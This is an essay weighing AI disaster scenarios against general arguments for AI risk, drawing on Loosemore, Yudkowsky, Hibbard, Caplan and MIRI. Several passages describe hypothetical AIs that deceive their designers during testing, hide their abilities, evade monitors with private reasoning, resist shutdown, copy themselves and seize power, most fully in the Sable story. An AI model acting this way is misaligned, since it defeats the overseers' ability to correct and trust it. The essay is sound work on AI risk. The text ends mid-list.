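# Can disaster scenarios stand in for a general theory of AI failure?

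## The argument over disaster scenarios and what each side claimed

In the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a disaster scenario is a specific story of how an AI system comes to cause a catastrophe. People who regard such systems as dangerous have told many of these stories, often about a machine that carries out a well-meant instruction in a way its makers never wanted. They usually also make a general claim, that AI systems of a broad kind will tend to fail dangerously, whatever the route. Critics have mostly attacked the stories. The dispute is about whether refuting a story weakens the general claim and, if not, what the story added to the argument.

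Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked scenarios in which an AI with friendly programming ends up harming the people it was meant to help. He was then at Wells College, and wrote the paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University in March 2014. He argued that the whole class of scenarios is "logically incoherent at such a fundamental level" that readers can dismiss it as extremely implausible. In 2015 he posted a longer version of the argument, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, on LessWrong, a discussion forum where several of the people he was criticising also wrote.

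In the comments there, Loosemore restated the premise under attack, that even if programmers give an AI goals that look favourable to humankind, the AI could pursue them in a way that leads to disaster. Under that premise, the programmers have tried to give the AI good goals. So if he proposed a fix and someone objected that he could not assume the programmers would implement it, that would be a bait-and-switch, that is, winning agreement with one claim and then defending or using a different one.

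A commenter answered that the scenarios "are merely illustrative". The commenter granted that Loosemore could probably guard against any specific failure mode (a way a system can go wrong, of which a scenario is one example), but argued that there would be many and that nobody could expect to guard against them all by sitting around thinking up exotic disasters. The commenter also allowed that Loosemore was doing more than rebutting individual scenarios, since he held that certain features of AI would in general make it careful and benevolent. Loosemore replied that he had answered this many times already and that nothing in his paper was specific to any one failure mode.

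It is hard to tell from these few lines whether the two disagreed about AI or only about what the stories were for. Answering that requires looking more closely at the stories, and then at the different claims people have attached to them.

### The dopamine drip and the smiley faces

The paper takes its title from a scenario that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described in a 2012 *New Yorker* article, "Moral Machines". Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure and wrote that it "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Luke Muehlhauser described a similar scenario in 2013 in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the passage that Loosemore quotes, an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness finds it easier to rewire human brains,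 so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars, than to build a utopia that suits the complicated wants people have now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the same institute, described the other scenario in a 2008 book chapter. In it, designers train a neural network, a program that learns from labelled cases, to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. They then build an AI whose goal is to produce whatever the network classifies as a smile. The network might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. The AI would behave well during development, while it was weak. Once it had surpassed its programmers and had its own molecular technology, it could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

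Yudkowsky aimed this story at the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who had written about superintelligent machines in 2001. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a response to a draft of the chapter, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. To Hibbard, reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. He also thought the story contradicted itself, because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Loosemore made the same complaint about the jars. He argued that most people would question the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed to bottle everyone to make them happy, and he saw no reason to call the same proposal superintelligent when it came from a machine.

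Yudkowsky extended the smiley-face example in a 2011 paper, in a way that anticipates the later quarrel. He argued that even a million training cases would not guarantee that the network's concept of a smile excludes every tiny smiley face an AI could engineer. If the designers somehow excluded them all, along with every microscopic doll of a smiling human, the AI would turn as much matter as it could get into "smiling human faces". The patch, a design change that blocks one known failure mode, would have exposed another.

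The designers might instead add what Loosemore calls checking code, a component that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea, but he warned that an AI that prefers satisfied programmers might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. His language hardened from version to version. In March 2014 he asked whether efficiency excuses an AI from all constraints. In the July version, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he called Yudkowsky's step "sleight-of-hand", and in 2015 he called it a bait-and-switch. He meant that Yudkowsky's scenario quietly assumed an AI that ranks efficiency above everything else, when designers could easily rank it lower. In the comments, he used "bait-and-switch"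 for a different move, which is to start with what engineers cannot do and shift to what they might not bother to do.

### The ideas behind the stories

A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than humans at nearly every task, or, as the introductory *Superintelligence FAQ* defines it, a mind much more intelligent than any human. The usual account of how one might arise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whom MIRI quotes. In 1965 Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In the disaster scenarios, nobody manages to stop the AI because it is superintelligent, but Hibbard and Loosemore argue that an AI that intelligent should have known better than to cause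 the disaster.

Friendly AI is the older name for an AI whose goals reliably serve human interests. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean benevolent and set out to describe the design features that would produce such an AI. Good intentions on the designers' part are not enough. If they want everyone to be happy and their AI tries to achieve this by putting everyone on a drip, the AI is not Friendly. The disaster scenarios are mostly about this gap between what designers intend and what their AI does.

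The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. One of the first commenters under the 2015 essay explained the idea with an AI programmed to maximise "benevolence" as defined in its code, a definition the commenter labelled B001. The AI may work out that humans mean something else by the word, say B002, but a program for maximising B001 gives it no reason to switch. If this is right, Hibbard's contradiction disappears, because the AI with the smiley faces has made no mistake about what a human face is. Loosemore replied that he had used "benevolence" in its ordinary human sense, and that his paper examined exactly the mismatch between that sense and the code. He said the commenter was therefore only repeating the position that the paper set out to refute.

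The orthogonality thesis is weaker than people often take it to be. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, says the common argument for it supports a "very weak thesis", namely that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible. This means an AI that understands people perfectly and wants to put them in bottles could exist, but it doesn't tell us whether anyone is likely to build one.

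Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a LessWrong conversation, applies this to the goal of reliably ruling out nuclear war. One participant could think of only two ways to achieve it: overwhelming force against anyone who might make or use a nuclear weapon, or the ability to talk every nuclear government into permanent disarmament. That participant thought either would amount to the power to take over the world. The other doubted that the search for less demanding solutions had been very imaginative, which is a fair doubt about many arguments of this type.

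The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made the general version of the argument in 2008, and Loosemore quotes it as a third scenario, which he calls the Gobbling Psychopath. Omohundro wrote that, without special precautions, an advanced AI will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He argued that this behaviour comes from the nature of goal-driven systems, even though nobody programmed it in. His argument explains the danger that orthogonality leaves out, since an odd goal is a threat mainly when the system that has it also has reasons to gather power. It is also less of a story than the other two scenarios, and more a prediction about a very large class of machines.

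### Four claims of different strength

People can use the dopamine drip story to support at least four different claims. In each, the AI pursues a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what its designers want. Here the target is some measure of human happiness, while the designers want people's lives to go well.

- A disaster is possible. Some AI with a well-meant goal could end by putting everyone on a drip.
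- This design fails. An AI that maximises the happiness reading, has the power to do as it likes and contains no further check would put everyone on a drip.
- Designs of this kind usually fail. Most powerful AIs that pursue a proxy for human welfare would do something about as bad as the drip.
- Every design fails. Whatever goal and whatever safeguards the designers choose, a sufficiently powerful AI would bring about some such disaster.

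One coherent example is enough to show that a disaster is possible. If no AI could be unstoppable and still miss so gross an error, as the charge of incoherence holds, then the drip scenario is impossible and proves nothing. But this rebuttal rules out only that scenario. Someone else can propose a better one, and the possibility of disaster stays open until a critic finds an argument that covers them all.

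Much of the original wording is only about what is possible. Marcus wrote "might", and Muehlhauser wrote that a well-meaning machine "could easily go awry". A reader of *Singularity FAQ*, the FAQ's earlier version, asked for one "would" to be changed to "might" or "could" because it seemed too strong. Such claims are weak because almost anything might happen. Yudkowsky agreed in a March 2016 comment at Econlib, an economics site, that "possibility" does not mean anything and that only probabilities matter. A defender who responds to criticism by claiming only that disaster is possible is saying something true, but it gives people little reason to act.

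The claim that this design fails is nearly the same as the example. In the story, the drip follows from the AI's goal, its powers and the lack of any check. If every step holds, the story proves the claim. To disprove it, a critic has to show that the same design, unaltered, would behave differently. Hibbard's objection is the right kind, because he denies that an AI with those powers would have that blind spot.

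Loosemore proposed to make efficiency a permanently second-class goal, and he expected a better architecture to give the checking code the last word on every plan. Each proposal describes a different AI from the one in the scenario. If it works, engineers have learned a useful way to avoid the dopamine drip, but the original design remains as bad as it was in the scenario. Loosemore replied that nobody should care about the original design. He wrote in the comments that an AI whose makers had not even tried to give it empathy would be like a bridge whose designer had not tried to use materials that could hold a person's weight. He seems right, because proof that a design fails matters only to the extent that someone might build that design or something close to it, and a scenario rarely comes with evidence about whether anyone would.

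Most of the argument is about whether designs of this kind usually fail, which is the claim a single story does least to settle. The drip scenario shows at most that one design in the class fails. It can't show what share of the class does, and storytellers naturally choose designs that fail. A rebuttal is also limited, because it removes only one case from a list of unknown length. To support "usually", a defender needs either a survey of many designs or a mechanism that operates in nearly all of them. A critic may be able to defeat a whole group of scenarios at once by refuting a shared assumption, a premise that every scenario in the group needs. Loosemore believed he had found one in the idea that the AI treats its own conclusions as infallible.

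Within a few lines, Marcus moved from saying that a design might fail to saying how often designs fail. He presented the drip as something that "might" happen, then wrote that "almost any easy solution that one might imagine" leads to some variation on the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the tale of a magical servant that carries out its orders too well. The drip is the only case for "almost any" in Loosemore's quotation, which joins two separate sentences and omits the text between them. Marcus's claim covers only "easy" solutions, so it leaves room for harder ones that work.

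The commenter on LessWrong was also making a claim about frequency, but counted the failure modes that a single design might contain, where Marcus had counted designs. If there are many failure modes and designers can foresee only some of them, most designs will still contain at least one that nobody blocked. That is consistent with the admission that Loosemore could block any particular failure mode someone named to him, just as a programmer can fix every reported bug and still ship software with bugs in it. On this reading, the commenter saw no bait-and-switch because the danger was always in the unnamed failure modes, and the named ones were examples of them.

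No number of examples can prove the claim that every design fails, but one safe design would refute it. Rebutting a scenario does not show that a design is safe. An AI with checking code might not resort to the drip and still fail in other ways.

Hardly anyone in the exchange seems to have held so strong a view. Loosemore attributed it to Omohundro, who he said believed that "every AI, no matter how well it is designed" will turn into a psychopath. But Omohundro's own sentences, as Loosemore quotes them, include exceptions: "without special precautions" and "without explicit goals to the contrary". Yudkowsky had written at length about the design features of a Friendly AI, which suggests he thought some design could work. Loosemore's own conclusion, however, is universal. He wrote that even the worst-designed AI of the type he was criticising "will never become" any of the three monsters,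 so a single good counterexample would refute his claim.

### Example and illustration

Calling a scenario "merely illustrative" invokes a distinction between examples and illustrations that Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca drew in *The New Rhetoric* (first published in French in 1958). An example supports a rule that the audience does not yet accept, while an illustration makes a rule they already accept clearer and more vivid. An example has to be beyond dispute because the rule rests on it, but an illustration can be doubtful or even invented as long as it strikes the imagination.

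The same story can serve as an example or an illustration, depending on the reader. Someone who already believes that powerful AIs will tend to have harmful goals, perhaps from thinking about orthogonality and instrumental convergence, can treat the jars as an illustration. Loosemore's rebuttal discredits the illustration but leaves that reader's belief unchanged. Newcomers don't yet hold the belief, and they were presumably Muehlhauser's intended readers, since his FAQ begins with the question of what the intelligence explosion is. He first states the rule that even a machine with benevolent motivations could easily go awry, then introduces the jars with "For example", which in ordinary English covers both of Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's categories. If the jars persuaded the newcomer, they were an example in the strict sense, and the newcomer should be less confident once the scenario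 turns out to be incoherent.

Loosemore did not accept the rule either. Calling the scenarios illustrations meant that they did not have to be sound, but it gave him no reason to believe the rule they illustrated. The commenter replied that there will be many failure modes and that designers will not foresee them all, but gave no argument for either point.

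## The view that scenarios only illustrate a general danger

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI have argued at length for the rule that the commenter took for granted. On their account, the argument rests on a few premises about powerful AI, and the drips and smiley faces only help people understand them. If they are right, a critic gains little by showing that one of the stories could have ended better, because anyone who accepts the premises will still expect a disaster.

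### The premises

In 2016 Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of four statements he denied, and Caplan printed them at Econlib with his replies. Somewhat shortened, they are:

1. Intelligence can serve any goal that is simple enough to specify, so AIs are not automatically nice (the orthogonality thesis).
2. An AI need not hate people to hurt them. Whatever it wants, it has reasons to gain resources, improve itself and hide its real aims until it is sure of winning (instrumental convergence).
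3. AIs may gain capability very rapidly, or end up far more capable than people, or both.
4. Together these points make unfriendly AI a critical problem, because by default an AI will do things we regard as harmful and will have ways of becoming powerful.

None of the four mentions drugs or smiles. Yudkowsky's wording includes a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, but postage stamps would work equally well. The paperclips only illustrate the argument, since a reader can doubt that anyone would build such a machine and still follow the reasoning about resources.

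Caplan had no trouble arguing with the list. He accepted instrumental convergence and agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He rejected rapid capability gain, on which he thought the economist Robin Hanson had won an earlier debate with Yudkowsky, and he rejected the conclusion. A reader can see where Caplan and Yudkowsky disagree, which is hard to do with the argument about the dopamine drip.

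MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction written mainly by Rob Bensinger, makes a stronger claim than the 2016 list, which says only that AIs will not be nice automatically. *The Problem* holds that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods is very likely to have the wrong goals. MIRI's main reason is that developers grow neural networks rather than design them. A training algorithm adjusts the network until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can check what goals lie behind that behaviour. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce and left us with a taste for sugar and fat that was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

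This is a version of the claim that such designs usually fail, and it includes a mechanism that would operate in nearly all of them. The mechanism may be wrong, but a critic would have to study how training works to show that.

*The Problem* also gives less weight to the older stories. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal for an AI, from inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the AI at all, and regards inner alignment as more fundamental. In MIRI's view, developers are not on track to cause a be-careful-what-you-wish-for disaster, because they are so far from being able to make an AI adopt a wish. The drip and the smiley faces are both stories of that kind of disaster. Someone who treats them as illustrations can give them up without loss, but someone who was persuaded by them has been worrying about a mechanism that MIRI now considers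 less pressing.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) separates its argument from its examples by setting out the argument first and putting the microscopic smiling pictures in a later section, labelled as illustration. It also points out that a vast number of such pictures would not be a catastrophe in itself, but would become one if the best way to make them were to dismantle large parts of the Earth. So even this story, which seems to be about a misunderstood goal, depends on the premise about resources to end in catastrophe.

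### The chain of patches

Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as the thing those machines want. When Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might settle for tiny smiley faces, Hibbard told him not to assume such a poor implementation. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, a post from 2008, granted him better implementations and described a new disaster for each. With the steps that Yudkowsky added in 2011, the chain runs like this:

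| What the designers reward | What the AI does once it is powerful |
|---|---|
| Anything a trained network classifies as a smile | Fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces |
| The same, with tiny smiley faces excluded | Makes microscopic dolls of smiling people |
| Real human faces only, and exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles | Takes people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and copies them |
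| Human agreement about what counts as happiness (Hibbard's 2004 revision) | Mass-produces something that resembles programmers saying yes |
| The programmers' satisfaction | Rewires the programmers' brains so that they are satisfied |

The smiley faces and the dolls are errors of classification, and Yudkowsky explains them by counting possible concepts. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images. He defines a concept as any way of sorting all those images into smiles and non-smiles, so there are 2^N possible concepts. Each new labelled image halves the number that remain. After a million labelled images, 2^(N − 1,000,000) concepts still fit every label, and a great many of them count a tiny smiley face as a smile. The labels cannot exclude those concepts if the training images included no tiny smiley face. Which of the remaining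 concepts the network learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others.

This count proves that the training data alone do not determine what the AI will treat as a smile, but not that the AI will classify smiles badly. The same arithmetic applies to every image classifier, and many still work on new pictures because their inductive bias is often close enough to ours. Hibbard could reasonably expect better networks to classify smiles as people do.

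Yudkowsky's other support for these steps is a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then tested it on 100 photographs they had held back. It got all of them right, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky says the story "might or might not be fact". Even if it is not, it can illustrate that success under one set of conditions does not guarantee success under another, but it is evidence about how often networks go wrong in this way only if it happened.

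The step to real faces is much harder to answer. Yudkowsky grants that the AI has learned Hibbard's concept of a smile exactly. It still commits an atrocity, because Hibbard wanted people to be happy but gave it a goal about their faces. Hibbard's complaint that a superintelligence would not confuse a doll with a person does not apply, since this AI makes no such mistake. Better perception would fix the first two designs in the table but would not improve this one.

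Yudkowsky argues in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, that ordinary testing would also fail to find the fault in time. While the AI is weak, it makes real people smile, and the designers take this as experimental confirmation of their method. A commenter on *Magical Categories* argued that an AI that wants as many smiles as possible would gain almost nothing from the few it gets by pleasing its programmers, compared with what it could make once it was free. Its real motive for behaving well would be to deceive them. The commenter changed the AI's motive but kept the ending, as one would expect if the story only illustrates a wider danger.

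*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which *Magical Categories* recommends to its readers, replaces the AI with an unintelligent device called the Outcome Pump, a time machine that keeps resetting events until a wish comes true. A user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user sets the machine to favour futures in which the mother is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The machine also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it gives a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses it. A future in which the user cannot reach the button therefore avoids this penalty just as well as one in which the user has no regrets. Because the Pump has no understanding, the objection that a superintelligence would have known better does not apply. The story shows that the trouble can come from selecting strongly for a wish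 that leaves out too much. But nobody can build the Pump, and the story's relevance to AI depends on whether real systems search for outcomes as single-mindedly as it does.

### Why the patches might never run out

All five disasters are imagined. Hibbard proposed two of the designs, Yudkowsky chose the other three, and Yudkowsky decided what the AI would do with each. The five cases therefore don't amount to a track record, and expecting the next design to fail too requires a separate reason. Yudkowsky later named the pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy", and the reason is that an AI blocked from one strategy would turn to the most similar one still open to it.

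Suppose an AI scores every plan and carries out the one that scores highest. The top plan is a disaster, so the designers forbid it and every similar plan they can think of. The AI then carries out the highest-scoring plan they did not forbid. Because the designers have not changed the scoring, whatever gave the original plan a high score still gives similar plans high scores. The new plan will probably be one of these, different enough to escape the wording of the ban but bad for much the same reason.

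*Extinction Risks from AI* gives the example of a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could obey and act through another robot, which the order did not mention. It could also copy its own code onto a nearby computer over the wireless network, fall in just the way that damages its memory of the order, or rub out the chalk. Someone might close each of these gaps, but few people would have listed all four in advance.

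Tax law works in a similar way. When a legislature closes a loophole, clients still want to pay less tax, so their accountants look for the nearest arrangement that the new rule does not cover. Some countries have responded with general rules against any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. These rules do not end avoidance, but they cover schemes that nobody had described when the legislature passed them.

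The argument does not show that patching must go on forever. If only forty bad plans scored higher than the best harmless one, forty patches would be enough. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the number of such plans is enormous and the designers have no general description that covers them. MIRI supports this by saying that developers are not superhuman and so cannot predict the strategies a superintelligence will think of. That seems right for an AI that searches every possible plan for the highest score, but less clearly right for one that considers only a modest range of familiar plans or stops once it finds a plan that is good enough.

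The designers could also change the scoring itself, and Yudkowsky thought they should. In *Magical Categories* he called the problem unpatchable but not unsolvable, and wrote that there are deep ways to address it but "no bandaids". The short version of his 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, describes Friendly AI as solvable, "but not simply or trivially so", and recommends that the AI learn human values in detail. He was criticizing the habit of answering each disaster with one more exception. His reply to Loosemore is therefore fairer than it first looks, because he had already said that he would not count a list of repairs as a solution, but it does not answer a critic who offers something better than a list.

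Loosemore believed his checking code was better because, much like a general rule against tax avoidance, it would look past the wording of a scheme to its purpose. Whether Yudkowsky's last step defeats it depends on how the AI treats the programmers' answers. If the AI wants their approval, changing their brains is an effective way to get more of it. If it wants to carry out their intentions and treats their approval as evidence of what those are, changing their brains would only destroy that evidence. The table covers the AI that wants approval. To extend the chain to the other AI, a defender has to argue that designers would fail to build it even if they tried. That is a claim about how people make AIs, and adding another disaster to the end of the table can't establish it.

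A page on *complexity of value* describes a similar chain, in which an AI must learn what "worthwhile happiness" means. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that all receive high rewards, and people then have to explain what they mean with more and more labelled data. The page calls this "a very bad example" that may still provide an important intuition. This is an unusually frank statement of the illustrative view, because it asks the reader to keep the intuition without relying on the example. The reader therefore still needs some other reason to trust the intuition.

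### Predicting the result without the route

If you play Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, you will lose. Nobody can predict all the moves it will use to beat you, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. If a friend suggested that Stockfish could trap your queen, you might show how you would save her. You would learn something about defending a queen, but you would still lose the game.

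MIRI compares a superintelligence to the chess engine Stockfish, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks people to imagine the world as a larger chess board on which machines make the better moves. MIRI says that predicting exactly what a superintelligence would do seems impossible today, and that this is no reason for optimism. If the comparison holds, the commenter who called the scenarios illustrative was right, because each scenario is only one possible line of play and refuting it does not rule out the others.

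The comparison shows that we can predict a result with far more certainty than the steps leading to it, so critics are wrong to demand the exact steps before they will worry. But the certainty in chess comes from facts about chess, some of which have no counterpart elsewhere.

The rules of chess make the program's victory your defeat, but an AI that gets everything it wants is a catastrophe only if it wants something bad for us. MIRI recognises this and argues separately that a misaligned superintelligence would have a motive to wipe out humanity and that it would be able to. The chess comparison supports the claim about ability. For the motive, MIRI relies on the argument about resources and on a comparison with a lottery. A lottery player either wins or loses, but the two results are not equally likely. In the same way, MIRI says, not knowing what a superintelligence would want does not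 make a good outcome as likely as a bad one, because most of the goals it could have would be very bad for us.

Designers, however, do not choose goals at random, as one reader objected under Caplan's post, citing the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Knowing how many goals are possible does little to predict which ones training will produce, just as knowing how many concepts are possible does little to predict which one a network will learn. MIRI would answer that training is too imprecise to produce one of the few safe goals, as natural selection was too imprecise in shaping our appetites. Whether that is true depends on how training works, and the chess example does not help settle it.

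Chess players also start with equal armies, whereas in a conflict with a superintelligence, people would start with all the factories, power stations and soldiers. Stockfish would lose to a competent amateur if it had only its king and pawns against a full set of pieces. MIRI replies that a superintelligence could think at least ten thousand times as fast as a person, which would give it about two centuries of work each week, and that it could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike. MIRI adds that the real world allows many more kinds of move than a chess board, so we could anticipate a hundred attacks and still miss most of the possibilities. It concedes that new technology takes experiments, and that a mind ten thousand times as fast would not invent things ten thousand times as quickly. How far thinking can replace experiments and material resources is a factual question, and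 we can't settle it by looking at chess, because a chess program knows every rule and can make any move as soon as it chooses.

Finally, people know they will lose to Stockfish because they have watched similar programs win a great many games. Nobody has a record of contests with superintelligences, so the forecast about AI has to come from the premises alone and can't be more certain than they are.

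### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put a long scenario between the argument and the proposals in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They present it as one example of how the disaster could happen and warn that nobody can know its actual course.

The company Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and runs it on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable performs better the more machines it runs on, and nobody knows in advance how capable it will be. It reasons mostly in long lists of numbers rather than English. It develops new ways of thinking, and a safety measure that had worked on earlier models fails to trigger. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so it solves some of the problems in a way meant to strengthen the thoughts it wants its future copies to have. It could prove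 the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. Later it breaks into Galvanic and replaces a smaller model with one of its own choosing. A pandemic follows, people hand over more and more computing power to fight it, and eventually everyone dies.

AI in Context, a video channel, retold the Sable story in a 40-minute film and listed its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the film, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies instead of one unified mind, and retrains itself directly instead of influencing Galvanic's training. The film also changes the episode in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back, and it simplifies the pandemic, which has several waves in the book. AI in Context wanted a simpler story and an AI more like present systems. It says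 it was not criticising the book's realism, and that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario.

If so much can change while the ending stays the same, the changed details seem not to matter. The choice of the Riemann hypothesis plainly doesn't, since any other hard problem would also have shown Sable hiding its ability. The film is some evidence for the illustrative view, because it shows that the story does not need one particular technical breakthrough.

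Other details can be replaced but not simply removed. Sable's private language explains why the people watching it do not notice its plans. If Sable reasoned in words, people could read its plans, and the story would need another explanation for their failure to stop it. They might have too much to read, Sable might write misleading reasoning, or the company might see the warning and carry on. Sable's ability to grow more capable with more machines plays a similar role in the book, because it lets one AI become dangerous before anyone has measured it. If many AIs improved gradually over several years, Galvanic and everyone else would have more chances to catch the problem, and the story would need to include reasons why they failed to use them.

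A storyteller can always invent such a reason, but there may not be one in reality. Being able to replace one detail with another therefore shows that the authors can imagine many routes, but not how many of those routes exist in the real world. Some reviewers complain that the book's stories cannot be tested at all. Objecting to the private language does not refute the book. But if a critic can show that monitors would catch an AI like Sable however it reasoned, then every version of the story that depends on secrecy fails for the same reason.

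Retelling a story can also weaken it by changing a detail that looks harmless. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's smiley faces as a fable, slightly more realistic than the story of King Midas. In Yudkowsky's version, the designers made smiles the AI's goal, so the AI makes no mistake by its own standards when it manufactures them. In the paper's version, the AI notices that happy people tend to smile and decides to measure its success by the number of smiles. This AI wants people to be happy, so it blunders when it substitutes smiles for happiness, and Hibbard could fairly say that a superintelligence would not make that mistake. The change does little harm to the paper's general argument, which rests on the observed tendency of AI systems to exploit loopholes in the measures that designers train them on.

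### Who has to prove what

In computer security, one working attack disproves the claim that a system is secure, because the claim covers every possible attack. MIRI reasons the same way about a superintelligence, which could prepare many routes to a takeover at once and would need only one to succeed.

Some industries require builders to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The operator has to look for hazards itself and argue that it has found the important ones and brought them under control. Answering the accident stories its critics tell is not enough. By this standard, blocking any named failure mode, as Loosemore can, is a small part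 of what a builder has to do, so the commenter who granted him that ability and stayed worried was applying an ordinary rule of engineering.

The strongest argument for the general view uses no scenarios. A safety case for a superintelligence would have to show that the AI is unable to do great harm, that something reliably prevents it, or that it doesn't want to. MIRI thinks that nobody can currently show any of these. A superintelligence is capable of great harm by definition. Developers could isolate one deep underground, but it would then be useless to companies, which want AI that affects the world. Training methods act on behaviour and leave the AI's inner goals unverified. Tests cannot verify those goals either, because an AI with a real chance to seize power is in a different situation from one in a test, and biding its time is an obvious strategy. MIRI may be too pessimistic about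 particular methods, but these objections apply to whole kinds of safety argument.

Safety engineering usually requires a system only to be "safe enough", however, so a known hole does not always defeat the claim that it is safe. Aviation regulators accept that an airliner could fail catastrophically, as long as the manufacturer shows that this is extremely improbable, around one in a billion per hour of flight. This works because a metal part does not look for the conditions in which it will break. Rarity is no protection against burglars and hackers, because they search for weaknesses. So the stricter rule applies to AI only if the AI will search for gaps in its constraints. MIRI argues that it will, because a system that pursues a goal persistently treats anything in its way as an obstacle, including people who want to correct it. A critic who rejects that premise can ask for the airliner's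 standard instead, though the builder would still have to meet it.

A more basic reply is that all this shows only that a design is unproven, and an unproven design may be harmless. Most front doors have locks that a skilled person could pick, yet most houses go years without a burglary. Caplan came close to this reply in 2016. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is automatically nice, including humans. He said that Yudkowsky's conclusion needed a different premise, that AIs have a "non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible, but mainly because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he thought that prospect was no scarier than the un-nice governments we already have.

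Caplan is right about the logic. The absence of a safety case can justify refusing permission to build, but it does not by itself justify forecasting a more than 90 percent chance that everyone will die. MIRI argues for both, and people convinced by the argument for refusal may not notice that the forecast needs further support.

How much risk is too much depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. Another commenter on Caplan's post, who had repaired bugs that corrupted files, hard drives and firmware, had always begun by restarting the machine and restoring from a backup, and pointed out that the universe has no reset switch and no backups. If so, a builder who can't show that a design is safe should not be allowed to go ahead because nobody has shown it to be dangerous, and a chance of disaster well below 90 percent would be enough to stop the project. The chance would still have to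 be real, which was Caplan's point. Yudkowsky replied by asking where Caplan's confidence came from, and whether he thought that a paperclip maximiser smarter than people would be harmless, that such a machine would never get much smarter than people, or that nobody would build one except on purpose.

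## The view that the scenarios share one false assumption

Hibbard and Loosemore attacked an assumption they thought every disaster scenario needed, because they did not want to refute the scenarios one at a time. The assumption is that an AI could be too intelligent for anyone to stop and still get human wishes wrong in a way that a child would not. If no such AI is possible, the scenarios with the drip, the jars and the smiley faces all fail.

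### Hibbard asks for a general problem

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about the smiley faces in June 2006, in public emails headed *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard began by saying that anyone able to build a superintelligence will also be able to make it recognise human expressions better than people do. Yudkowsky answered the next day that the example illustrated a general problem with learning from labelled cases. He said that a network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake as the army's tank detector. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so it does not receive the code as a set of instructions that it can look over and hand back if the result seems foolish.

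One illustration did not satisfy Hibbard. He asked Yudkowsky to say which of two things must result from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. One was a failure of intelligence, where the system never becomes capable. The other was a failure of friendliness, where it becomes capable and does harm. If Yudkowsky could not show either in general, he should at least attack a strong design, and Hibbard listed what it would contain:

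- It recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning as people change.
- It counts a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill the miserable.
- It combines people's happiness, for instance by averaging, so that it gains nothing just by changing how many people there are.
- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on people who need help.
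- It models what makes each person happy in the long term, and how people affect one another.

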